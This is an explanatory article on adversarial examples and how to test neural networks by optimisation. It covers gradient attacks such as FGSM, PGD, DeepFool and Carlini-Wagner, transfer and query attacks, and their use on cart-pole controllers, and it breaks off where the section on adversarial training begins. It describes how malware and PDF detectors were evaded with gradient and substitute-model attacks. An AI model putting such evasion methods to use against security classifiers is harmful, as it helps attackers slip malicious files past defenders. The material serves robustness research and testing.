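# Adversarial examples and adversarial training as precedents for testing neural networks by optimisation, from classifiers to control systems

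## What does it mean to test a neural network by optimisation?

Testing a neural network by optimisation means searching for conditions under which it fails, using a numerical measure of failure to guide the search. The best-known results of such searches are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong output. Researchers first observed them in deep networks in 2013, in image classifiers that were otherwise very accurate. In the university lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a picture of a pig that a network labels an airliner after a change too faint for a person to notice. Much of the later research either builds stronger searches, usually called attacks, or trains networks to withstand them. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst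 inputs that a search can find. The same approach applies to networks that control machines, where a failure may be a fall or a collision.

### The general form of the search

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class, with the highest-scoring class as its answer. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Developers set the weights using the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The loss is low when the correct class gets a high score and high when some other class does. Training lowers the loss using its gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure on other images.

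The same calculus works on the image. Differentiating the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, gives a gradient with one entry per pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the gradient has 3,072 entries. Calculating all of them together takes about as much computation as a training step. Moving each pixel value slightly in the direction of its entry raises the loss on that picture.

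Mądry and colleagues write the two problems in matching form, with θ for the weights, x for the image and y for its correct label:

Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in Δ

δ is the perturbation that the search adds to the image, and Δ is the set of perturbations that the tester permits. Methods for very different systems share this second form, in which the search chooses a perturbation from a permitted set to maximise a measure of failure. The tester wants to know whether the label is wrong, but almost any tiny change to the image leaves that yes-or-no result unchanged, so it gives the search no direction. The search uses the loss as a stand-in because the loss changes gradually, so its gradient usually provides a direction.

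### Norms and the perturbation budget

With no limit on δ, the search is trivial, since it could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. Every permitted perturbation must therefore leave the correct answer unchanged. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state the usual assumption that small changes, by some chosen measure, do not alter the true class. The measure is commonly a norm, a single number for the size of a perturbation. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size allowed. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

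A robustness figure means little without its norm, because different norms allow different changes to the input. One common budget for CIFAR-10 images is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software rescales these to run from 0 to 1. The budget lets the search change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 levels, about 3 percent of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. Another common budget for the same images is 0.5 in the L2 norm. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. But the L2 budget allows the search to change a single value by half its range if the others stay the same, and the L-infinity budget forbids this.

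Norms are convenient but leave out a good deal. Rotating a picture by a few degrees changes many pixel values by large amounts without changing what the picture shows. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker may rewrite a program as heavily as he likes provided that it still does its harmful work. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a network that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, although one that passes may still fail elsewhere. This justifies using norm budgets as a first test, but not as the only one.

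### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal, which may be to produce any wrong label or one particular label. For a malware detector, the only mistake that matters may be labelling a malicious program as harmless.

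A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can do neither, but may still be able to submit inputs and read the scores or labels that come back. Researchers who evaluate defences normally assume white-box access, following the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping a method secret. Developers who test their own network already have the weights, so white-box testing suits them even when they expect no attacker and only want to know the worst case.

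A threat model also makes a claim of robustness testable. Without one, either nothing can refute the claim or any sufficiently large change does. The size of the bound matters a great deal in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) attacked a classifier that combines a network's internal representations at several noisy image resolutions. An earlier version reported wrong results because a bug produced perturbations ten times larger than the bound allowed. In the corrected version, attacks adapted to the defence stayed within the bound and still cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 percent.

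Such results consist of clean accuracy, the share of test inputs a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) reports a clean accuracy of 94.38 percent and a robust accuracy of 1.25 percent under a standard gradient attack with a budget of 8/255. Defended networks are far more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 of them at the same budget, and the most robust had 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best undefended network in that comparison reached 99.5 percent clean accuracy, 5.9 percentage points higher than the most robust defended one.

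Robust accuracy is measured under a stated attack, but the quantity of interest is the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. The measurement can overstate this share but not understate it, because a better attack may find perturbations that the stated one missed.

### Random tests, directed search and proof

A simpler way to look for failures is to try perturbations at random. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* reports this test on the same ordinary classifier, using random perturbations from the same permitted set, and accuracy fell only from 94.38 to 91.31 percent. For 79.17 percent of the test images, at least 99 percent of random perturbations left the label correct. Yet under the gradient attack, the network misclassified all but 1.25 percent of images. So for more than three quarters of the images, a directed search found a failure even though failures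 take up at most about a hundredth of the permitted set.

Random testing can estimate how often a system will fail in use, provided the test conditions resemble those of actual use. After a million trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Rare failures, however, take many random trials to find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure, and a 95 percent chance would require about three billion. A directed search may reach the same failure in a few hundred steps if the measure of failure rises as the search approaches it, but the result does not show how often that failure would occur in use.

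When a search finds an input on which the network fails, anyone with the network can check it. A failed search shows only that this search, with its particular measure of failure, starting points and number of steps, found nothing. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the claim is that no attack exists. They also argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that chance will not do so either. The argument is sound when the search really is powerful, but researchers have often misjudged how powerful their searches were. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks. They obtained lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

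Only a proof covers the whole permitted set. Formal verification represents a system mathematically and either produces a counterexample or proves that none exists. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain that verification has difficulty with large systems because it must account for every possible execution. At the time, it could handle small networks but generally not those with millions of weights. A proof also holds only for the set and mathematical model it specifies, and it depends on the verification software working correctly. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts the search for failures, the estimation of failure probabilities and formal methods into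 one framework, which makes sense because none of them is a good substitute for the others.

### A controller in a closed loop

A classifier gives one answer per image, which completes the test of that image. A controller is a rule, here usually a network, that repeatedly turns observations into actions, and each action affects what the controller observes next. The controller and the system it acts on therefore form a closed loop. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, call the controller a policy.

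The standard teaching example is a cart that balances a pole. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, documents a version in which the cart runs on a frictionless track and the pole is hinged to the cart. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is what the controller receives, which here is the same four numbers, though real sensors add noise and may miss some of them. The action is a push of fixed strength to the left or right. A run starts with each of the four numbers within 0.05 of zero and lasts up to 500 steps. Its trajectory is the sequence of states. The requirement is that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre at every step. One recorded run can show that a controller breaks a requirement like this, but no finite run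 could show that it breaks a requirement that the pole *eventually* come to rest.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing control methods, give the physics. The angular acceleration of the pole is

θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m_p l θ̇² sin θ) / (m_c + m_p)] / [l (4/3 − m_p cos² θ / (m_c + m_p))]

where θ is now the pole's angle from the vertical, θ̇ its angular velocity, F the push, m_c and m_p the masses of cart and pole, l half the pole's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The term g sin θ grows with the lean, so a pole left alone falls faster and faster. The push enters with the opposite sign, which is why pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leans brings the pole back up.

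A perturbation can enter this loop in several places, and the simulator of Yuan and colleagues supports all of the following:

- Initial state: the run may begin with the pole already leaning or the cart already moving.
- Observation: the controller may receive a wrong angle while the pole itself stays where it is.
- Action: the push that reaches the cart may differ from the one that the controller chose, for instance because a motor responds weakly.
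- Disturbance: an outside force, such as a gust of wind, may act on the cart or the pole during the run.
- Physical parameters: the cart or the pole may be heavier or longer than the one in training, and *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023), for example, raises the mass of the pole from 0.1 to as much as 3.0.

Terminology varies. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) refers to observation, action and environment disruptors, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays, altered rewards and changes to the scene or the task. Keeping the entry points separate is useful because a controller may be more sensitive to some than to others. When Chen and colleagues tested a robot controller that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, it kept 95 percent of its normal performance under their largest change in gravity but 33 percent under their strongest image blur.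 The tests used graded levels of severity, so they show uneven sensitivity but do not find the worst case for either change.

The search keeps the same general form for a control system. In the formulation of Corso and colleagues, a tester chooses a sequence of disturbances, a simulator turns it into a trajectory, and the tester looks for a trajectory that breaks the requirement. For the cart and pole, the measure of failure could be the largest lean at any step, so a run that peaks at 11 degrees counts as closer to failure than one that peaks at 3. An attacker who may alter all four observations at each of 500 steps has 2,000 numbers to set, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, but each alteration can affect every later state.

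The budget is harder to choose than it is for pixels, because the four numbers have different units. A change of 0.05 is about a quarter of the permitted lean in radians, but about a fiftieth of the permitted travel from the centre. A single epsilon for all four is therefore arbitrary unless someone rescales them. What counts as a wrong output also changes. A classifier is wrong if it mislabels a photograph of a pig, but a controller that pushes in the wrong direction may do no harm, because it can make up for the push at the next step.

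## How do gradients find inputs that a classifier gets wrong?

### Evasion before deep learning

Spammers evaded automatic filters long before researchers attacked deep networks. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in ordinary mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject, dates its formal study to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could fool a linear spam filter while leaving the text readable. A linear filter adds up one weight for each word in the message and compares the total with a threshold, so an attacker who knows the weights can tell which words to add or remove.

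In a nonlinear classifier no such fixed list exists, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. The gradient supplies a list that holds near one particular input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, used it against small neural networks and support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes so as to leave the widest margin. Their classifiers give each file a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and solves

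minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application. Pushing the score as low as possible is better for the attacker than just crossing zero, since the defender could catch a borderline file by moving the threshold slightly. At each iteration the algorithm computes the gradient, scales it to unit length and moves x a fixed step against it. If x is now further than d_max from x₀, the algorithm projects it back onto the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.

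They tested this on PDF files, which their classifiers judged by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy but removing them may corrupt it, so they allowed only increases. With the detector's threshold set to flag 0.5 percent of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack raised the count of the most influential keyword to its upper limit, then did the same for the next.

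The neural networks looked much more robust, but mostly because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stalled after a few steps or never started, a kind of failure researchers later named gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones. This gave the search a direction even where the score was flat, and many more of the files were misclassified as legitimate.

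### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the problem to deep image classifiers. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l chosen by the attacker, they posed the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

where f(x) is the label that the network gives. The second condition, known as a box constraint, keeps every pixel value in its legal range. This reverses the attack problem described earlier. That one fixes a budget and looks for the highest loss inside it, whereas this one fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The answer is a distance for each image, and a tester with those distances can work out the accuracy at any budget.

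Since the label itself gives a search no direction, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on it with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss here is measured against the wrong label l, so lowering it makes the network favour l. The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalised. If c is too high, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. They solved the problem for a series of values of c to find the smallest perturbation that succeeded. They used L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex, bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the perturbation it finds may be larger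 than the true minimum.

The distortion was surprisingly small. On AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012, it averaged 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen images, measured as the root mean square of the changes to the pixel values. That is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Szegedy and colleagues made the network label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

They also compared adversarial changes with Gaussian noise on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The results indicate that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely readable to people, but the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly.

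Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that nearly every image has one close by, much as every real number has rational numbers close to it. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a small change to its input. The limits for its eight main layers multiply to about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this large one does not prove that any change is actually enlarged that much.

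### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that no pockets are necessary and that a linear model with enough inputs already has the problem. Take a model whose score is the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and let an attacker change each input by at most ε. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which gives δ = ε sign(w). Every input now pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

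ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

This sum of absolute weights is called the 1-norm.

Now suppose the signs come from coin tosses. Each input still moves by ε, but about half the contributions cancel the other half. The average change is zero. Since the variances of independent contributions add up, the typical size of the change is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the 1-norm is n times that magnitude and the 2-norm is √n times it, so the chosen signs move the score √n times as far as random ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ratio is about 55. With weights of magnitude 1 and the usual budget of 8/255, the chosen perturbation moves the score by 96 and a random one typically moves it by 1.7. The ratio is largest when the weights are equal in magnitude, which is the best case for the attacker, and falls to 1 when only one weight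 is nonzero.

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given image its loss behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. Substituting the gradient for w gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The method takes one gradient computation per image. For a two-class linear classifier, it finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent at ε = 0.25. That is a large budget, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered ones. At the same budget, a nonlinear network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

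Two further observations supported their account. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a broad continuous range rather than isolated pockets. They also attacked a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its response peaks at certain points and falls off in all directions. It misclassified 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2 percent.

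### What the explanation predicts for a controller with few inputs

The cart-pole controller described earlier reads four numbers. If it weights them equally, a perturbation with the best signs moves its output only √4 = 2 times as far as a typical random perturbation. Four numbers have only 16 combinations of signs, so a tester can try them all, or expect to find the best one after about 16 random draws. An image with 3,072 values has 2³⁰⁷² combinations, so random draws have almost no chance of finding the best one.

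The linear model therefore predicts that controllers with a handful of inputs are much less prone to this kind of failure, because four tiny changes, for example, cannot add up to a large one. A small perturbation can still change the output a great deal if the controller responds very steeply to one input, but then random testing should reveal the problem almost as well as a gradient does. The prediction does not apply to controllers that read camera images, which have many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues worked only with classifiers, so this is a deduction from their model that they did not test.

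The deduction also covers only one decision at a time. Over a run of 500 steps, the attacker has 2,000 numbers to set. If every alteration had the same effect on the pole's final lean, the best signs would change that lean √2000, or about 45, times as much as random signs. The real advantage would be smaller because the effects are unequal: an early push can grow or die out over the following steps. Even so, the many steps of a closed loop can make up for much of the dimension that a single decision lacks.

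### Where the linear account falls short

Tanay and Griffin (2016) noted in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the linear explanation was generally accepted. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested its central assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Most image classifiers consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and its slope changes at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every border along a straight line between two inputs.

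The line from an image to its gradient-sign version crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie in the same region. The crossings might not matter if the slopes were all similar, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250 percent, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away.

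Another measurement seems to conflict with this result. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tracked the score of the wrong class along straight lines from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold because the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient can change a great deal from region to region while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. An attack needs only a steady climb along its own line. This would explain why one step in the gradient-sign direction so often works but is rarely the best step available.

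The linear account also doesn't explain errors that have nothing to do with many small changes adding up. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, using a few numbers such as the distance and bearing of the other plane. Along one head-on approach, they found a short stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". They also found a sizeable area behind the aircraft where an intruding plane on the left could prompt a weak left turn towards it. A typical grid of test points missed most of this. So a controller with few inputs may be safe from the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described and still give odd advice in places that coarse sampling misses.

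### Many small steps

Since the gradient changes along the way, the obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x₀′ = x, x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ + α sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x′ₖ, y)))

If a pixel value moves more than ε from its original or outside the valid image range, the clip operation resets it to the nearest permitted value. The step α was one brightness level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For an ε of 8 levels, that gives 10 steps, enough to move a pixel to the edge of its permitted range.

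On Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, the single-step method halved accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images at a budget of only 2 levels. Raising the budget to 32 then made almost no difference, as one would expect if the first gradient is accurate only close to the original image. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, where the perturbation had ruined the picture for people as well. Below about 48 levels, the iterative method caused more errors than the single-step method, with much finer changes.

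Cruder changes sometimes work better for the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues also printed their adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still got many of them wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that the crude single-step perturbations survived this process best. Those that survived worst came from an iterative variant that steers each image towards the class the network rates least likely. When a controller takes its input from a camera, a tester has to consider whether a perturbation found in the pixel data could reach the camera.

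Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the same procedure in the language of optimisation, as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Projection clips each value separately under the L-infinity norm, and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε under the L2 norm. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The attack of Biggio and colleagues already used a gradient step followed by a projection.

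PGD's important addition was to start each run at a random point in the permitted set. The attacker can run the search many times and keep the input with the highest loss, which reduces the risk of getting stuck on a minor peak. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks into interchangeable parts, lists the random start as the feature that distinguishes PGD from the other attacks it covers.

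A loss surface with thousands of dimensions might have a few very high peaks that nearly every search misses. To check for them, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, yet their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that any attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do no better than PGD, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

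Searching harder can still find more errors. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports tests of a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The classifier's accuracy was 95.6 percent against the fast gradient sign method and 93.2 percent against PGD with 40 steps from one starting point. It fell to 89.3 percent against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which takes 2,000 gradient computations per image. The 40-step search would have missed more than a third of the errors found by the strongest of these searches. Restarts can reach peaks in the loss that are similar in height, yet only some of them may make the classifier get a borderline image wrong.

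### DeepFool

PGD needs a budget in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the question of the smallest perturbation and answered it with geometry. Take a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Its boundary is the flat surface on which f is zero, and the shortest way there is straight across, along w. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

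δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the score divided by the steepness with which the score changes.

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, moves to where the boundary would be if the network were linear, and computes a new gradient there. It repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by 2 percent because the procedure tends to land exactly on the boundary. With many classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current class. For each wrong class, DeepFool divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, and it moves toward the class with the smallest result. For the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the 1-norm of that difference. The same quantity appears in the fast gradient sign method, but DeepFool uses it to find how large ε has to be.

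Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the average L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image. On one CIFAR-10 network it was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for the L-BFGS attack and 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, L-BFGS more than 50 and the sign method 0.18. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, which was designed for the L-infinity norm and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of them. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, and DeepFool's advantage there was mainly speed.

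DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, because each step is only the best one for the current linear approximation. The size of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a later attack of the same family that also pulls each step back towards the original image and uses random restarts. Both additions helped it find smaller perturbations than an improved version of DeepFool.

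### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner started from the penalty form of Szegedy and colleagues. They tried seven losses with three ways of handling the box constraint to find which worked best, using the same optimiser throughout.

The choice of loss mattered most. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Carlini and Wagner tested a loss that measures the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, using either probabilities or logits. In attacks on digits with randomly chosen targets, the loss succeeded 44 percent of the time with probabilities and every time with logits. When a network is very sure of its answer, changing the logits barely changes the probabilities, so a loss based on probabilities has almost no gradient. For one such loss, the average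 gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. No single constant c can balance the loss against the size of the perturbation over such a range.

Their chosen loss, for a target class t, is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner expression is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. Once the target has overtaken it by a margin κ, the loss stops falling and the optimiser spends its remaining effort on shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 0 the attack aims for the boundary itself, and a larger κ gives a more confident mistake.

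The box constraint causes trouble for its own reasons. Clipping the image after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping is part of the objective instead, a pixel pushed beyond its limit has no gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems with a change of variables. They wrote the altered image as

x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

and searched over v. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever v is, and no constraint remains. The complete L2 attack is

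minimise ‖½(tanh(v) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(v) + 1)) over v

They searched for the smallest c that gave a successful attack by trying a value, then raising or lowering it according to the result. When comparing losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method. Afterwards, the attack rounds each pixel value to one of the 256 levels used in an image file. Rounding can undo such a small perturbation, so they restored the attack with a further search that changes one pixel value at a time.

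The attack has two variants for other norms. The L0 version, which aims to change as few pixels as possible, runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run it fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and it stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. Penalising only the largest change does not work, because the optimiser then reduces the change to one pixel while the change to another grows.

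Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded against undefended networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its perturbations were 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks, both in L2 norm and in the number of pixels changed. It also broke defensive distillation, a defence that earlier attacks had mostly failed to break. The attack is better at finding the smallest perturbation, but this advantage largely disappears when the maximum perturbation size is fixed. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network, PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 46.8 percent after 30 steps, while ordinary PGD reduced it to 45.8 percent after 20.

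Researchers still use the Carlini-Wagner attack and adapt it to new network designs. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) studies networks with an unusual final layer that had seemed to resist the attack, and derives a version that targets that layer.

### Attacks that carry over from one network to another

All these methods need the network's gradients. Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on that an attacker can sometimes succeed without them, because adversarial examples made for one network may also fool another. To test this, they trained networks A and B, with different layer sizes, on one half of the MNIST training images, and network C, with the same layer sizes as A, on the other half. The table gives the percentage of altered test images that each network misclassified. The upper rows use the smallest perturbation that fooled the source network, and the lower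 rows use the same perturbation enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Altered images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, made for A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Smallest change, made for B | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Smallest change, made for C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Enlarged change, made for A | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Enlarged change, made for B | 96 | 100 | 22 |
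| Enlarged change, made for C | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

In most cases, the smallest perturbations caused errors in other networks at rates only a few percentage points above noise. This is unsurprising because such a perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary of its own network, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Enlarging the perturbations by about two thirds made them transfer much better, especially between networks that shared training data. Even between networks trained on separate data, the enlarged perturbations caused 8 to 18 times as many errors as noise of the same size.

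Goodfellow and colleagues explained this transfer between networks with their linear account. If adversarial examples fill broad regions, a perturbation only needs to point roughly the same way as the second network's gradient. Networks trained for the same task should have roughly similar gradients, because they all learn something close to the best linear classifier for the data. This would also explain why networks often agree on the wrong answer. On altered digits that both models got wrong, a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label as a deep network 84.6 percent of the time, while a far less linear radial basis function network did so 54.3 percent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that linear behaviour causes a large part of the transfer, but not all of it. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described the causes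 as poorly understood and cited experiments in which transfer failed.

An attacker can exploit transfer by training a substitute classifier. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collected 100 files, submitted them to the target detector and recorded its outputs. The attacker then trained a substitute of the same type on those outputs and used the substitute's gradients to make files that evaded it. These files evaded the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the idea to substitutes and targets that used quite different learning methods, and to commercial classifiers that Amazon and Google hosted online.

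For a tester, however, perturbations transferred from another network are a weak substitute for direct access to the network being tested. The defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was still 86.0 percent against perturbations made for an ordinary network of the same design, so someone who had tried only this attack would have thought the defended network almost invulnerable. Accuracy fell to 64.2 percent against perturbations made for a separately trained copy with the same defence, and to 50.0 percent under a direct attack with the same number of steps.

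### Attacks that only ask questions

An attacker without gradients can also estimate them by querying the network. If the network returns scores, the attacker raises one input value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two resulting losses by 2h. This approximates one entry of the gradient. After repeating it for each input value, the attacker can run PGD as usual. If the network returns only labels, a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker must either work close to the decision boundary, where the label does change, or train a substitute network.

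Biggio and Roli argue that such attacks always require some knowledge, although they are commonly described as requiring none. An attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and therefore roughly what data its developers trained it on. The attacker must also know which kinds of changes can affect the classifier. Adding unexecuted code to a malicious program, for example, will not affect a detector that watches how programs behave when they run.

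The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows with the number of inputs. At two queries per input, one estimate takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 8 for the four observations of the cart-pole controller. Black-box access is therefore hardly an obstacle to testing a single decision of a small controller. It is a greater obstacle to testing a whole run, because with 2,000 numbers to alter, one gradient estimate takes 4,000 simulated runs.

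## How does adversarial training work, and what does it achieve?

### From a stored pool to one-step training

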